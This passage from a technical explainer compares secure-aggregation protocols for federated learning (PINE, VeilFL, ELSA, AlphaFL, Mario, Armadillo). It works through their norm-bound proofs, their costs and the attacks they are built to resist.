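Rothblum and colleagues use a shorter proof, which Boneh, Boyle and colleagues published in 2019. The worker arranges the coordinates in a square table and uses one polynomial per row. For the update (2, 3, 1, 4), the first row is 2 and 3, so f₁(1) = 2 and f₁(2) = 3. The second row is 1 and 4, so f₂(1) = 1 and f₂(2) = 4. The worker sends h = f₁² + f₂², whose values are the sums of the squares in each column, h(1) = 4 + 1 = 5 and h(2) = 9 + 16 = 25. Their sum, 30, is the squared length of the update.

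With d coordinates, the table has √d rows and √d columns. The degree of h grows with the number of columns, so it is about 2√d instead of 2d. However, the servers must evaluate √d row polynomials at the random position. They can reveal these values to each other because each row polynomial also has a random value at position 0 that hides the coordinates. They can then multiply the revealed values directly, without a Beaver triple.

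The proof has about 4√d numbers, by the formula Rothblum and colleagues give. For 1.2 million parameters, this is 35 kB instead of 19 MB. For 100 workers, each server sends the other less than 2 MB, compared with 1.9 GB for a norm check with Beaver triples.

### How a long update can look short

These proofs alone don't prevent wraparound. For example, the update (10, 1) has squared length 101, which is 0 modulo 101. A worker can give a valid proof that this 0 is at most 16, even though the update's length is about 10 and the limit is 4.

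With a larger modulus, an update's squared length is less likely to wrap around by accident, but an update that does wrap around is more damaging. Rothblum and colleagues consider updates of length at most 1, which the worker multiplies by 2¹⁵ and rounds to integers, so the limit becomes 32,768. They use a modulus of about 2⁶⁴. An update whose squared length wraps around must be at least 2³² long, or about 4.3 billion, which is 131,072 times the limit. One such update among 100 would move the average by more than 1,300 times the limit.

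Earlier protocols rule this out by making the worker prove that each coordinate is within a limit. Ignoring signs, suppose that each coordinate of the toy update may have at most three binary digits, so that it is at most 7 and the squared length is at most 98. The worker sends shares of each digit instead of each coordinate, and proves that each digit is 0 or 1. For example, the worker splits the coordinate 3 into the digits 0, 1, 1, and the servers rebuild it as 4 · 0 + 2 · 1 + 1. A coordinate of 10 needs four digits, so it doesn't fit.

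Every digit takes up as much space as a whole coordinate, because a share of a digit has to be a random number modulo the full prime for the servers to add it up with the rest. A coordinate with 16 digits therefore takes sixteen 64-bit numbers instead of one. Rothblum and colleagues put the communication of these protocols at 16 to 32 times that of sharing the update without a proof. For 1.2 million parameters, a worker would upload at least 154 MB instead of 9.6 MB, and the upload would take at least 12 seconds at 100 Mbps.

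Researchers had tried several ways around this. In Prio+, a 2022 variant, the worker sends one-bit shares of individual bits, but the servers must then convert them with oblivious transfer, which adds communication. Another 2022 protocol, by Talwar, avoids that communication but enforces the length limit only loosely. Even with a tolerated error rate of 1%, it might accept updates 50 times longer than the limit.

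### PINE's test with random combinations

PINE relies on the wide gap between honest and wrapped updates. Once the worker has proved that the squared length modulo the prime q is at most the limit B, the true squared length is either at most B or at least q. The servers therefore only have to distinguish short updates from very long ones, without measuring each coordinate.

To do this, they draw a random number z for each coordinate, with z equal to 0 with probability ½ and to 1 or −1 with probability ¼ each. They multiply each coordinate by its z and add up the results. The sum is small for a short update, because the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and usually large for an enormous one.

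In the toy example, the test could require the sum to lie between −8 and 8. An honest update of length at most 4 always passes, since its two coordinates can't add up to more than 5. For the hostile update (10, 1), the sum is 10z₁ + z₂. If z₁ is 0, the sum is −1, 0 or 1 and the update passes. If z₁ is 1 or −1, the sum is at least 9 in absolute value and the update fails. It therefore passes with probability exactly ½.

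Computing the sum needs no communication, because the multipliers are public. The worker proves that the sum is in the allowed range by sending shares of the sum's binary digits. Earlier protocols use this kind of range proof for every coordinate, but PINE needs one only for each random combination, and the number of combinations doesn't grow with the number of coordinates. The short polynomial proof for the squared length also covers the claim that each digit is 0 or 1.

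Rothblum and colleagues prove that an update that wraps around passes each test with probability at most ½, whatever its coordinates are. Their argument distinguishes two kinds of updates:

- **One coordinate is very large**, meaning more than twice the edge of the allowed range. Add up all the other terms first. If this partial sum is inside the range, then adding or subtracting the large coordinate moves it outside, which happens with probability ½. If the partial sum is outside, then the large coordinate gets the multiplier 0 with probability ½, and the sum stays outside.
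- **No coordinate is very large.** The update must then have many sizeable coordinates, because its squared length is at least q. The sum of so many random terms is close to a normal distribution, and this distribution is so wide that little of it falls inside the allowed range, even after reduction modulo q.

An attacker should therefore put the excess in one coordinate, as in (10, 1). With a 64-bit modulus, an update that spreads the excess over many coordinates passes a single test far less than half the time.

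### The chances of error

The servers run this test 51 times, each with fresh random multipliers, so an enormous update passes every time with probability at most 2⁻⁵¹, or about 4 · 10⁻¹⁶. Rothblum and colleagues add the small error of the polynomial proof and get a total error below 2⁻⁵⁰.

An honest update can also fail by chance, if the random signs line up with its coordinates. A failure would harm privacy as well as accuracy, because the servers would learn that the update points in roughly the same direction as those signs. For an honest update, the probability that a sum exceeds α times the norm bound is at most 2e^(−α²). With α = 8, this is about 3 · 10⁻²⁸ per test, which is small enough to ignore for most purposes. Widening the range from 1 to 8 times the norm bound adds only three bits per test.

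To reduce the risk further, PINE lets an honest worker fail a test without the servers noticing. The worker attaches a hidden bit to each test, 1 if the test counts and 0 if it doesn't, and proves that the bits add up to the required number. The servers learn that enough tests succeeded but not which ones. To bring the leakage below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, PINE uses 56 or 57 tests and allows one to fail.

The norm bound applies exactly to the integers that the worker shares, so rounding can cause the servers to reject an honest worker's update. If a worker clips its update to length 1 and then rounds each coordinate to the nearest multiple of 2⁻¹⁵, the rounded update can be slightly too long. Rounding towards zero avoids this because it never lengthens the update.

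### What the proof adds to the upload

Rothblum and colleagues calculated PINE's communication from its parameters instead of measuring it in a running system. The table uses their figures for a 64-bit modulus and shows how much PINE adds to the upload for two probabilities of accepting an update that is too long.

| Parameters | Shares without proof | Proving every digit | PINE adds, error 2⁻⁵⁰ | PINE adds, error 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
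|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80 kB | over 1.2 MB more | 14 kB (18%) | 28 kB (36%) |
| 100,000 | 800 kB | over 12 MB more | 22 kB (2.8%) | 44 kB (5.5%) |
| 1 million | 8 MB | over 120 MB more | 36 kB (0.45%) | 71 kB (0.89%) |
| 10 million | 80 MB | over 1.2 GB more | 104 kB (0.13%) | 208 kB (0.26%) |

For small models, the random tests take up most of the proof. Their size is fixed, so the percentage falls quickly as the model grows. For large models, most of the proof is for the squared length, and that part grows only with the square root of the number of parameters. PINE doesn't shrink the shares.

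PINE also reduces computation. For an update with a million parameters, each server performs about 8 million multiplications, compared with 607 million if the worker proves every digit. Including additions, many of which come from the random combinations, PINE needs about 82 million operations instead of 1.5 billion. These figures are also calculated.

A variant of PINE avoids the random tests by changing how the worker splits its update. The worker draws Gaussian noise R and sends −R to one server and x + R to the other, much as in LSFL. Each server checks that its own share isn't too long, so the sum can't be long enough to wrap around. For 100,000 parameters, the proof adds about 1.5% to the communication. For 10 million, the variant needs a larger modulus, which adds 12.6%.

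The drawback is that one server now receives a noisy copy of the update instead of a uniformly random number. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 2⁻⁵⁰, the formula of Rothblum and colleagues gives noise in each coordinate of about 84 times the norm bound, which hides a single update well. But if a worker sends similar updates in 1,000 rounds, the server can average them and reduce the noise to about 2.7 times the norm bound.

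### Sending the proof in one message

In the version described so far, the servers choose the random multipliers and positions after they receive the shares, so the worker would have to stay online to answer a second message. PINE avoids this with the Fiat–Shamir transform, in which the worker applies a cryptographic hash function to what it is about to send and uses the output in place of the servers' random choices. Since the worker can't predict the output, it can't tailor its update to those choices.

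Neither server may see the whole message, so the worker hashes each server's part separately, together with a random blinding value, and then hashes the two results. Each server recomputes the hash of its own part and uses the other hash as the worker supplied it. The servers then compare results once and accept or reject the update.

With the Fiat-Shamir transform, an attacker can try one blinding value after another on its own computer until the hash produces multipliers that let a bad update pass. The interactive version doesn't allow this. Rothblum and colleagues note that their error bounds are for the interactive protocol and that users should choose a smaller error to compensate.

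A rough calculation suggests that an attacker could break the 2⁻⁵⁰ setting by trial and error. An attacker with one enormous coordinate needs that coordinate to get the multiplier 0 in all 51 tests, which takes about 2⁵¹ attempts. A machine that makes a billion attempts per second would need about 26 days, and several machines would be faster. The attack is especially feasible if the attacker can prepare the update before the round begins. The 2⁻¹⁰⁰ setting would take far more than a trillion times as long to break and adds less than 1% to the upload for a million parameters, so it seems the better choice for training.

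### VeilFL: who sent the bad update

PINE limits the length of each update, but not how many updates one worker sends. A worker that submits 1,000 updates of the permitted length has 1,000 times the influence of an honest worker that submits one. The servers could make workers log in, but that would reveal who takes part, which is sensitive in some applications.

*VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) adds anonymous credentials to PINE and leaves its norm check unchanged. A registered worker can prove that it is entitled to take part without revealing who it is. Its credential produces a new pseudonym each round, so submissions from different rounds can't be linked. If two submissions in the same round carry the same pseudonym, the servers discard both before they run PINE.

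Each submission also contains an encrypted tag. If both servers sign a statement that PINE rejected the submission, or if the worker submitted twice, a committee can decrypt the tag. This reveals a stable code for the worker but not its identity, so the servers can count how often the same worker misbehaves. Once the count reaches a preset number, a second committee can help identify the worker. A consortium of hospitals could thus overlook a single faulty update but act on repeated ones.

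On a laptop processor, the credential part of the 2026 prototype took a worker 2.1 ms to create and a server 3.0 ms to check, and it added 1,248 bytes to the upload. These figures exclude PINE's computation and the network, so they don't test PINE's calculated overhead. They show that the credentials add little, since their size doesn't depend on the model.

The tracing relies more on honest servers than the norm check does. Nobody else can rerun PINE without both servers' private shares, so the servers' signatures are the only evidence of a bad update. A dishonest server could make an honest update fail by sending a wrong message during the check, which would add to an innocent worker's count. Mishra and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that both servers follow the protocol.

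### Standards and deployments

Engineers at Cisco, Cloudflare, Google and the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) are turning Prio's approach into a common specification. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), whose version 22 came out in August 2026, describes protocols that let several servers compute statistics over private measurements and detect invalid ones. No server sees a measurement as long as one of them is honest. The draft specifies Prio3, for general-purpose sums, and Poplar1, for finding common strings, but not PINE.

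The draft comes from a research group of the Internet Research Task Force, the research counterpart of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Its intended status is "informational", so it won't be an IETF standard even when finished. The related Distributed Aggregation Protocol, which covers the exchange of messages between devices and servers, was an IETF working group draft in 2023.

Prio3 adds a lot of communication to training because it proves that every digit of every coordinate is valid. Rothblum and colleagues estimate that dpsa4fl, a 2023 open-source project that uses Prio3 for federated learning, needs at least 16 times the communication of sharing without proofs. The specification is therefore practical for counts and short vectors, but large models need something like PINE.

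Rathee and colleagues cite deployments of Prio that compute statistics rather than train models. Mozilla tested it for Firefox in 2018, and Apple and Google used the approach for COVID-19 exposure notifications in 2021. For training, these deployments mainly show that the basic protocol works on ordinary devices. They provide little evidence about the overhead of updates with many coordinates, or about hostile workers who adapt to a norm bound over many rounds.

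## ELSA and AlphaFL: keeping updates private when a server cheats

Most of the two-server protocols described so far assume that both servers follow the rules. Rathee and colleagues designed ELSA (2023) to keep updates private from a server that cheats, even one that colludes with hostile workers, and to enforce a norm bound. AlphaFL (2025) also protects the correctness of the total.

### Two attacks by a malicious server

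In ELSA, as in Prio+, a worker writes each coordinate in binary and shares every bit separately. To share a bit x, the worker picks bits x₁ and x₂ that are equal if x is 0 and different if x is 1, then sends x₁ to S1 and x₂ to S2. The servers accept only a fixed number of bits per coordinate, which limits the coordinate's size without any proof from the worker.

The servers can't add up bits in this form across workers, so they convert them to additive shares using x = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. Only computing the product x₁x₂ requires communication. S1 holds two random numbers, v₀ and v₁. S2 holds v₀ if its bit is 0 and v₁ if its bit is 1, and S1 doesn't know which. S1 keeps −v₀ as its share of the product and sends S2 the number u = v₀ + v₁ + x₁. S2's share is u − v₁ if its bit is 1 and v₀ if its bit is 0.

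Suppose that all arithmetic is modulo 64, v₀ is 20, v₁ is 33 and S1's bit is 1. S1's share is then −20, or 44, and it should send u = 54. The table shows what happens if it sends 59 instead:

| | S2's bit is 0 | S2's bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| S2's share if S1 sends 54 | 20 | 54 − 33 = 21 |
| Product from the two shares | 44 + 20 = 64, or 0 | 44 + 21 = 65, or 1 |
| S2's share if S1 sends 59 | 20 | 59 − 33 = 26 |
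| Product from the two shares | 0 | 70, or 6 |

The error changes the result only if S2's bit is 1. In that case S2 doesn't know v₀, so it can't tell that 59 is wrong. S1 can make the error so large that the worker's update exceeds the norm bound. If the servers reject the update, S1 learns that S2's bit was 1 and combines it with its own bit to get x. Prio+ limits the size of each coordinate but not the norm, so the errors go into the published total, and S1 could learn one bit of every coordinate in a single round.

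A malicious server can also drop workers, as S1 could in SecureFL. Here, S1 claims that all honest workers but one failed the checks, then subtracts its accomplices' updates from the total to get the remaining honest worker's update. A semi-honest server does neither, so a proof for semi-honest servers doesn't cover these attacks.

### Random numbers from workers that nobody trusts

The conversion uses the numbers v₀ and v₁, and the norm check uses random pairs (a, a²) to square each coordinate. The servers could generate these numbers together, but that would account for most of the protocol's communication. In ELSA, each worker generates them for its own update. The worker learns nothing from this, since it already knows the update the numbers mask and never sees those for other updates.

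A hostile worker could send false pairs. If its coordinate is 4 and a is 5, it can claim that a² is 10 instead of 25. The servers then compute the square of the coordinate as 16 − 15 = 1, and the update looks shorter than it is. To prevent this, the worker has to send two pairs for every coordinate, and the servers use up one to check the other. Suppose the extra pair is b = 8 and b² = 64. After the worker has sent everything, the servers draw a random odd number t, say 3, and reveal e = ta − b = 7. This is safe because b is random and the servers throw the second pair away afterwards. They then compute, on shares,

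t² · (claimed a²) − (claimed b²) − 2tea + e².

For an honest worker, this is 225 − 64 − 210 + 49 = 0. For the worker that claimed 10, it is −135. The worker could have hidden the error by lowering its claim for b² by 135, but only if it had known that t would be 3. With t = 5, it would have needed to lower the claim by 375. In the setting Rathee and colleagues tested, a false pair survives the check with probability at most 2⁻⁶¹. The pairs need 128-bit numbers for this check, although the servers compute the squared length with 64 bits.

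The numbers for converting bits have a structure that makes them easier to check. For each bit, S1 holds a random number q, and S2 holds either q or q + Δ, depending on its bit. Δ is a secret number that stays the same throughout one worker's update. The servers check all the bits at once with a single random combination, which requires S2 to send two 128-bit numbers per worker. A hash function then turns q and q + Δ into v₀ and v₁.

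### A digest of the expected messages

Because the worker chose all the shares and random numbers, it can compute every message the servers should exchange while checking its update. It hashes these messages into a short digest and sends the digest to both servers. In the example, the worker computes the digest from 54. If S1 sends 59 instead, S2's hash doesn't match the digest, and S2 stops processing the update.

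S2 has to stop before S1 learns whether the update passed, because that result would reveal the bit. The servers therefore open the results of all checks only after comparing the digests. The worker also needs t to finish the digest. As in PINE, it derives random values like t by hashing its own data, so it sends only one message and can then go offline.

A hostile worker that colludes with S1 can send S2 a digest that matches false messages. This affects only that worker's own update, so it reveals nothing about anyone else. The digest doesn't cover the final addition of updates, because no worker knows the others' shares. An error that S1 adds at that stage shifts the total by the same amount whatever the updates are, so it reveals nothing about them either.

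Like Prio's proofs, this method works only for rules that judge each update separately, which excludes Krum and the median.

### The minimum number of updates

The digest doesn't stop S1 from getting honest workers dropped. S2 can't tell whether S1 sent a false message or the worker sent a false digest, so it has to drop the worker either way. If this happens often to the same workers, S2's operator may become suspicious, but ELSA doesn't guarantee that every honest update is used.

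To protect the remaining workers, S2 opens the total only if it contains more than a set fraction τ of the round's updates. If 100 workers take part, at most 20 are hostile, and τ is one half, any total S2 opens contains at least 51 updates, at least 31 of them honest. But if 50 workers are hostile, S1 can leave just one honest update in the total. Rathee and colleagues propose choosing τ from an estimate of how many workers are hostile. That number is hard to estimate for an open service, where S1's operator could register many phones as workers.

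Even with enough honest updates, the total may reveal part of one of them. Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues (2025), in *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, point out that updates with many zeros are vulnerable, because sometimes only one worker has a non-zero value at a given position. In a language model, for example, the parameters for a rare word may change only for the worker whose text contains it. The total for those parameters then equals that worker's values, however many others took part.

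### What ELSA guarantees

Hostile workers may be present in every row of the table, and they may collude with the corrupt server.

| Servers | Honest updates stay private | Norm bound holds | Total is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one is corrupt, and it is semi-honest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One is malicious | Yes, except for what the total reveals | No | No |
| Both collude | No | No | No |

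The formal definition that Rathee and colleagues use does not guarantee correctness when a server is malicious. The malicious server first learns the correct total and can then choose what the honest server accepts as the result, so it can choose the weights of the next model.

This can harm privacy in the next round, because workers compute their new updates on those weights. For instance, S1 could set a neuron's weights so that it reacts only to a rare kind of record. If one worker has such a record, that worker's gradient may stand out in the total. In *Mario*, Nguyen, Lepoint and Trieu describe related attacks in which a malicious server gives workers different or modified models and extracts their data even though the updates are securely aggregated. ELSA's privacy theorem covers what the protocol's messages reveal beyond the total, but not what a total computed on a manipulated model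 reveals.

### ELSA's speed and uplink

Rathee and colleagues ran the servers on two 32-core cloud machines in Ohio and Virginia, with a third machine simulating all the workers. They tested 50 to 200 workers and updates with 200,000 to 800,000 parameters. Protecting privacy against a malicious server took 7–25% more time than protecting it against a semi-honest one and added almost no traffic.

Rathee and colleagues also compared ELSA with RoFL, a single-server design in which workers prove that their updates are short enough. With 48 workers and 8-bit values, ELSA took 1.9 to 18.1 seconds per round for three models, while RoFL took 278 to 4,742 seconds, which made ELSA 146 to 305 times faster. However, they couldn't run RoFL's code and took its times from the RoFL paper, which used similar but not identical machines.

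ELSA was up to 8 times faster than Prio when the two were compared on only the limit on each coordinate, because the available Prio code didn't support a norm bound. But Prio's servers exchange far less data. With 200 workers and 500,000 parameters, each ELSA server sent 12.8 GB, compared with about 10 kB in Prio.

The workers' uplink is a bigger obstacle. For 100,000 parameters, each worker uploaded 51.6 MB with ELSA and 59.1 MB with Prio, whereas an unprotected update takes 0.4 MB. Most of ELSA's upload consists of the numbers for converting bits, which take 16 bytes per bit, or 512 bytes per 32-bit parameter. A worker with a slow connection can leave some of the random numbers to the servers:

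| What one worker uploads | Bytes per parameter | 1.2 million parameters | Time at 100 Mbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update and all random numbers | 548 | 658 MB | 53 s |
| Update and pairs for squaring | 36 | 43 MB | 3.5 s |
| Update only | 4 | 4.8 MB | 0.4 s |

This adds work for the servers. In a test without protection against a malicious server, runtime and server traffic roughly doubled when 10% of workers sent no random numbers. When half of them sent none, runtime tripled and server traffic grew sixfold. When 10% of workers left only the conversion numbers to the servers, runtime rose by just 5%.

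The worker could also send short seeds that the servers expand into the conversion numbers. With the method that Rathee and colleagues favour, this would cut the 512 bytes to about 28, but they had not implemented it as of 2023. PINE, which came out later that year, needs about 8 bytes per parameter for large models.

The timings for 32-bit values also understate the work, because Rathee and colleagues compute the squared length modulo 2⁶⁴, which is too small by their own condition for preventing wraparound. An update with four coordinates of 2³¹ and zeros elsewhere has squared length 2⁶⁴, which becomes 0 and passes the check. For 100,000 parameters of 32 bits, the modulus would need about 81 bits. The 8-bit comparison with RoFL doesn't have this problem.

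### AlphaFL: detecting a false total

*AlphaFL* (Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues, 2025) protects the total as well as the updates. It uses message authentication codes, tags that let the servers detect altered values. The servers hold shares of a secret key α, and every hidden value x comes with a hidden tag αx. Suppose x is 5 and α is 7, so the tag is 35. If S1 adds 2 to its share of x, the servers reconstruct x as 7, which should have the tag 49. To pass the check, S1 would have to add 14 to its share of the tag, but it can't compute 14 without knowing α. With the 63-bit keys in the tests, a false value passes with probability at most about 2⁻⁵⁷.

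The tags stay valid when the servers add or multiply values, so they also cover the final sum, which ELSA's digest does not cover. If a tag is wrong, the honest server stops the round. A malicious server can still halt training this way, but it can't make the honest server accept a false total, so it can't choose the next model's weights.

AlphaFL has two versions, which differ in how the tags are created. In the fast version, every worker learns the key α and tags its own update. All workers share the same α, so if even one of them reveals it to S1, S1 can forge any value. In the slower version, the workers and servers compute the tags together using a cryptographic protocol that hides α from all of them. Jiang and colleagues found that the corresponding protocol in MP-SPDZ, a software library for secure computation, leaks α if a worker colludes with a server.

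They measured both versions against ELSA on one machine with 48 virtual processors, a simulated network delay of 1 ms and 10 Gbps of bandwidth. The table gives seconds per round:

| Workers | Parameters | ELSA | AlphaFL, no collusion | AlphaFL, collusion allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 28.7 |
| 40 | 100,000 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 111 |
| 10 | 300,000 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 84.8 |
| 40 | 300,000 | 12.2 | 21.4 | 338 |

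AlphaFL's 25–79% increase in runtime over ELSA therefore applies only if no worker colludes with a server, whereas ELSA's privacy guarantee also covers such collusion. If collusion is possible, AlphaFL takes 19 to 28 times as long as ELSA, and its traffic for 40 workers and 300,000 parameters rises from 9.4 GB to 387 GB.

The times leave out preprocessing, in which AlphaFL's servers generate 32 tagged random bits per parameter for each worker, or 128 million for 40 workers and 100,000 parameters. ELSA's workers supply most of its random numbers during the round. The true gap is therefore probably larger. The conference that published AlphaFL lists its code as reproduced, and an extended version, last revised in June 2026, adds more security proofs.

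Jiang and colleagues also ran RoFL themselves, using 16-bit values. It took 14,107 seconds for a model with 273,000 parameters, while the fast version of AlphaFL took 2.9 seconds. This supports the earlier finding that RoFL is much slower, although the test used only four workers.

### A norm bound that follows the updates

ELSA uses a public norm bound. Honest updates usually shrink as training converges, so a fixed bound becomes too loose. AlphaFL sets the bound in each round to the average norm of all the updates. This average depends on private data, so the servers compute it on secret shares and never reveal it.

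The servers also have to hide which updates passed. Otherwise, hostile workers could send updates of several lengths and work out roughly where the bound lies from which ones are rejected. The servers therefore multiply each hidden update by a hidden 1 or 0 and add up the results. They reveal only the number of accepted updates and stop if there are too few. For the selection step, Jiang and colleagues designed a method called silent select, which halves the traffic of the usual method.

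Hostile workers can still move a hidden bound if it is the average update length. Suppose eight honest workers send updates of length 1 and two hostile ones send updates of lengths 100 and 10. The average is 11.8, so the servers reject the update of length 100 but accept the one of length 10. If the bound were the median, it would be 1 and the servers would reject both. An average can also exclude honest updates when there is no attack. For example, if four honest updates have lengths 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, the bound is 1 and the servers reject the last two.

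Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that FLAME and RoFL recommend the median, and leave the choice of bound to other research. Computing a median on shares requires sorting, but there is only one length per worker to sort, so it would add little to the total traffic.

Their pseudocode also mistakenly squares the average of the squared lengths before comparing each squared length with it. If honest updates have length 1,000 after scaling to integers, the limit on length becomes 1,000,000. A system should compare each squared length with the average of the squared lengths or, better, with their median.

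### Mario: more than two servers

With two servers, the honest one can detect cheating but can't finish the round alone. Mario avoids this problem by using more servers. The servers jointly create an encryption key, and each worker encrypts its update and sends it to a leading server, which adds up the encrypted updates. Any t of the n servers can decrypt the total together, but fewer than t can't decrypt anything.

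With five servers and t = 3, two malicious servers can't read any update, and the other three can still decrypt the total. In general, Nguyen, Lepoint and Trieu guarantee a correct result if fewer than half of the servers are malicious. Setting t = n keeps updates private even if n − 1 servers are malicious, but then a single server can block the result. With only two servers, no choice of t would guarantee both privacy and a correct result if one of them is malicious.

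The leading server could cheat by asking the other servers to decrypt a single worker's update instead of the sum, so they check that the ciphertext is the sum before helping to decrypt it. Workers use a method from a single-server system to prove that the values in their updates lie within a permitted range.

Nguyen, Lepoint and Trieu report that Mario is 3.4 times faster than ELSA and 283 times faster than Prio+, which would make ELSA about 83 times faster than Prio+. Jiang and colleagues measured a factor of 6 to 12, however, and Rathee and colleagues found that ELSA and Prio+ took similar times with 200 workers and 200,000 parameters. The results evidently depend a lot on the set-up, so the factor of 3.4 is also uncertain.

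### How much a norm bound limits

ELSA and PINE limit the norm of an update but not its direction. Suppose the servers accept n updates of length at most B, and f of them are hostile. The hostile updates add up to a vector of length at most fB, because a sum of vectors is never longer than their combined lengths, so they contribute at most fB/n to the average. They reach this limit if the hostile workers all send the same vector of length B. The figure of 2fμ/n given earlier is twice as large because it measures the change from what those workers might have sent honestly.

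With 100 workers, 5 of them hostile, and B = 1, the hostile updates can contribute a vector of length at most 0.05 to the average. The damage this can do depends on how well the honest updates agree. If the 95 honest updates have length 1 and typical cosines of 0.3 with one another, their contribution has length about 0.53, and the hostile part is less than a tenth of that. If their cosines are only 0.01, because the workers hold very different data, the honest updates mostly cancel out and their contribution has length about 0.14, so the hostile part is more than a third as long.

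Hostile workers can also push the model in the same direction every round, so a shift of 0.05 per round can add up to 50 over 1,000 rounds. If the shift damages the model on common inputs, the honest workers' gradients counteract it, because their data include such inputs. On rare inputs, there may be no honest data to correct the shift, and backdoors exploit this.

Rathee and colleagues justify the norm bound with a 2021 study by Shejwalkar and colleagues, which found that in realistic deployments it works as well as more complex rules against attacks on overall accuracy. The bound works less well against backdoors. Jiang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that backdoors on rare inputs can survive for a long time despite a norm bound, and they cite findings that a strong attacker can avoid detection by occasionally weakening its attack.

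The ELSA and AlphaFL experiments didn't measure model accuracy under attack, so they add no evidence about the bound. VeilFL (2026) can trace workers whose updates repeatedly fail PINE's check, but this doesn't affect an attacker whose updates always pass.

### Norm bounds and distance-based rules

Krum can do better or worse than a norm bound, depending on how similar the workers' data are. When honest updates differ widely, a short hostile update can be closer to all of them than they are to each other. In the earlier example, the 95 honest updates have length 1 and cosines of 0.01, so the squared distance between any two is 1.98. A hostile update of length 0.1 that points directly against the honest average is at a squared distance of about 1.04 from a typical honest update. Krum therefore selects the hostile update, even if only one worker sends it, and the model moves in the wrong direction.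 Under a norm bound, the same worker would shift the average by at most 0.01.

The scatter condition in Krum's proof excludes this case, but training often violates it when workers hold different kinds of data.

Krum is stronger than a norm bound when honest updates agree closely. Suppose 60 honest workers send updates of length 1 that have cosines of 0.9 with each other, and 40 hostile workers send updates of length 1 in the direction opposite to the honest average. The squared distance between two honest updates is 0.2, while the squared distance between an honest and a hostile update is nearly 4, so Krum picks an honest update. A norm bound accepts all 100 updates, and the length of the average falls from about 0.95 to 0.17. With enough hostile workers, the average would reverse direction.

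A norm bound therefore suits a service with many phones, when few are hostile and their data differ widely. A rule that compares updates, such as Krum, suits a small consortium whose members have similar data, where a few compromised members could make up a large share of the total. Protecting such a rule against a malicious server would require tags like AlphaFL's, which can cover any computation. With Krum, this would take a lot of computation and communication because the rule uses many products and comparisons.

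## Armadillo: the same aims with one server

ELSA and PINE enforce a norm bound on updates that no server can read, but both need a second server whose operator won't collude with the first. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) enforces the same kind of bound with one server and a group of workers that does the second server's job.

### The dispute over the second server

The first problem with using two servers is deciding who runs the second. According to Ma and colleagues, an organisation can either run both servers itself and isolate them from each other, which is rarely realistic, or place one elsewhere, which adds engineering work and operational risk. They note that industry has consistently chosen a single server for federated learning. If one organisation owns both servers, non-collusion is only its promise not to combine the data they hold. Even with two owners, outsiders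 cannot check that promise, because the protocol's messages look the same whether or not the operators privately pool their shares. The operators could also do so years later if they kept the shares.

Supporters of two servers can reply that a single-server design replaces the assumption that the servers don't collude with another assumption. Whatever hides an update must be kept from the server, so the workers have to hold it. They then have to do more computation, some must stay online, and not too many may collude with the server, which is as hard to detect as collusion between two servers. Prio's deployments show that several servers can work in practice, although for statistics and not for training. Ma and colleagues concede that some multi-server protocols run faster than single-server ones.

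### Masking an update with a short key

In Armadillo, each worker hides its update with a secret key of 256 numbers, however many parameters the model has. Each parameter has a public row of numbers. The worker multiplies this row by its key, then adds a little random noise and the parameter's value, which is scaled up so that the noise can't obscure it.

Suppose that the key has only two numbers, the public row is (17, 42), the scale is 100 and all arithmetic is modulo 1009:

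| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Key | (5, 8) | (20, 3) | (25, 11) |
| Row times key | 421 | 466 | 887 |
| Noise | 4 | −6 | −2 |
| What the server receives | 725 | 960 | 676 |

If the server learns the total key, (25, 11), it can compute 17 · 25 + 42 · 11 = 887 and subtract this from 676. The result is −211, or 798, which rounds to 800, so the total is 8. The noise stops the server from working out a single worker's key by solving equations, because it turns that task into the learning-with-errors problem, which cryptographers believe is hard.

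### What the helpers do

The server needs the sum of the workers' keys but must not see any individual key. Before training, a random draw selects a small group of workers as helpers, which Ma and colleagues call decryptors. Each worker hides its key in a polynomial and sends each helper one value of that polynomial, encrypted so that the server can pass it on without reading it.

Worker 1's key is 5 and 8, so it might use f(t) = 5 + t + 4t², which has f(0) = 5 and f(−1) = 8. It sends the three helpers f(1) = 10, f(2) = 23 and f(3) = 44. Worker 2 might use g(t) = 20 + 19t + 2t² and send them 41, 66 and 95. Each helper adds its two values and sends the sum to the server, which receives 51, 89 and 139. Only one polynomial of degree 2 fits these three sums, 25 + 20t + 6t², and its values at 0 and −1 are 25 and 11. A single helper's value reveals nothing about either key.

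A hostile worker could send a correct value to one helper and a false one to another. If the helpers simply left out the false values they noticed, they would add up different sets of workers, and their sums would no longer fit one polynomial. Armadillo prevents this in three rounds:

1. Every worker sends its masked update, the encrypted values for the helpers, and commitments to both. A commitment is a short number that fixes a value without revealing it. The worker also sends proofs that everything is consistent.
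2. The server discards workers whose proofs fail. Each helper decrypts its values, compares them with the commitments and reports any mismatch, together with a proof that it decrypted correctly. A hostile helper therefore can't get an honest worker excluded.
3. The server sends all helpers the same final list. They add up the values for the workers on it, and the server reconstructs the total key.

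An ordinary worker takes part only in the first round.

In the main setting, Armadillo uses 512 helpers and polynomials of degree 331. Any 76 helpers together learn nothing about a key, while 332 can reconstruct it. The security theorem allows at most 75 hostile helpers. The server can correct false sums from hostile helpers if the number of missing helpers plus twice the number of hostile ones is at most 180. If at most 5% of all workers are hostile and at most 5% drop out, a random draw of 512 helpers violates these limits with probability 2⁻⁵². If both percentages rise to 10%, Armadillo needs 832 helpers.

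### Proving the norm bound

The proof relies on the fact that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. Suppose the update is (2, 3) and the norm bound is 4, as in the Prio example. The squared length is 13, and 16 − 13 = 3 = 1² + 1² + 1² + 0². The worker commits to the four extra numbers and proves that the squares of 2, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 0 add up to 16. If the update were too long, the difference would be negative, and squares can't add up to a negative number. The worker uses a type of proof called Bulletproofs, which hides the update and whose size grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries in the update.

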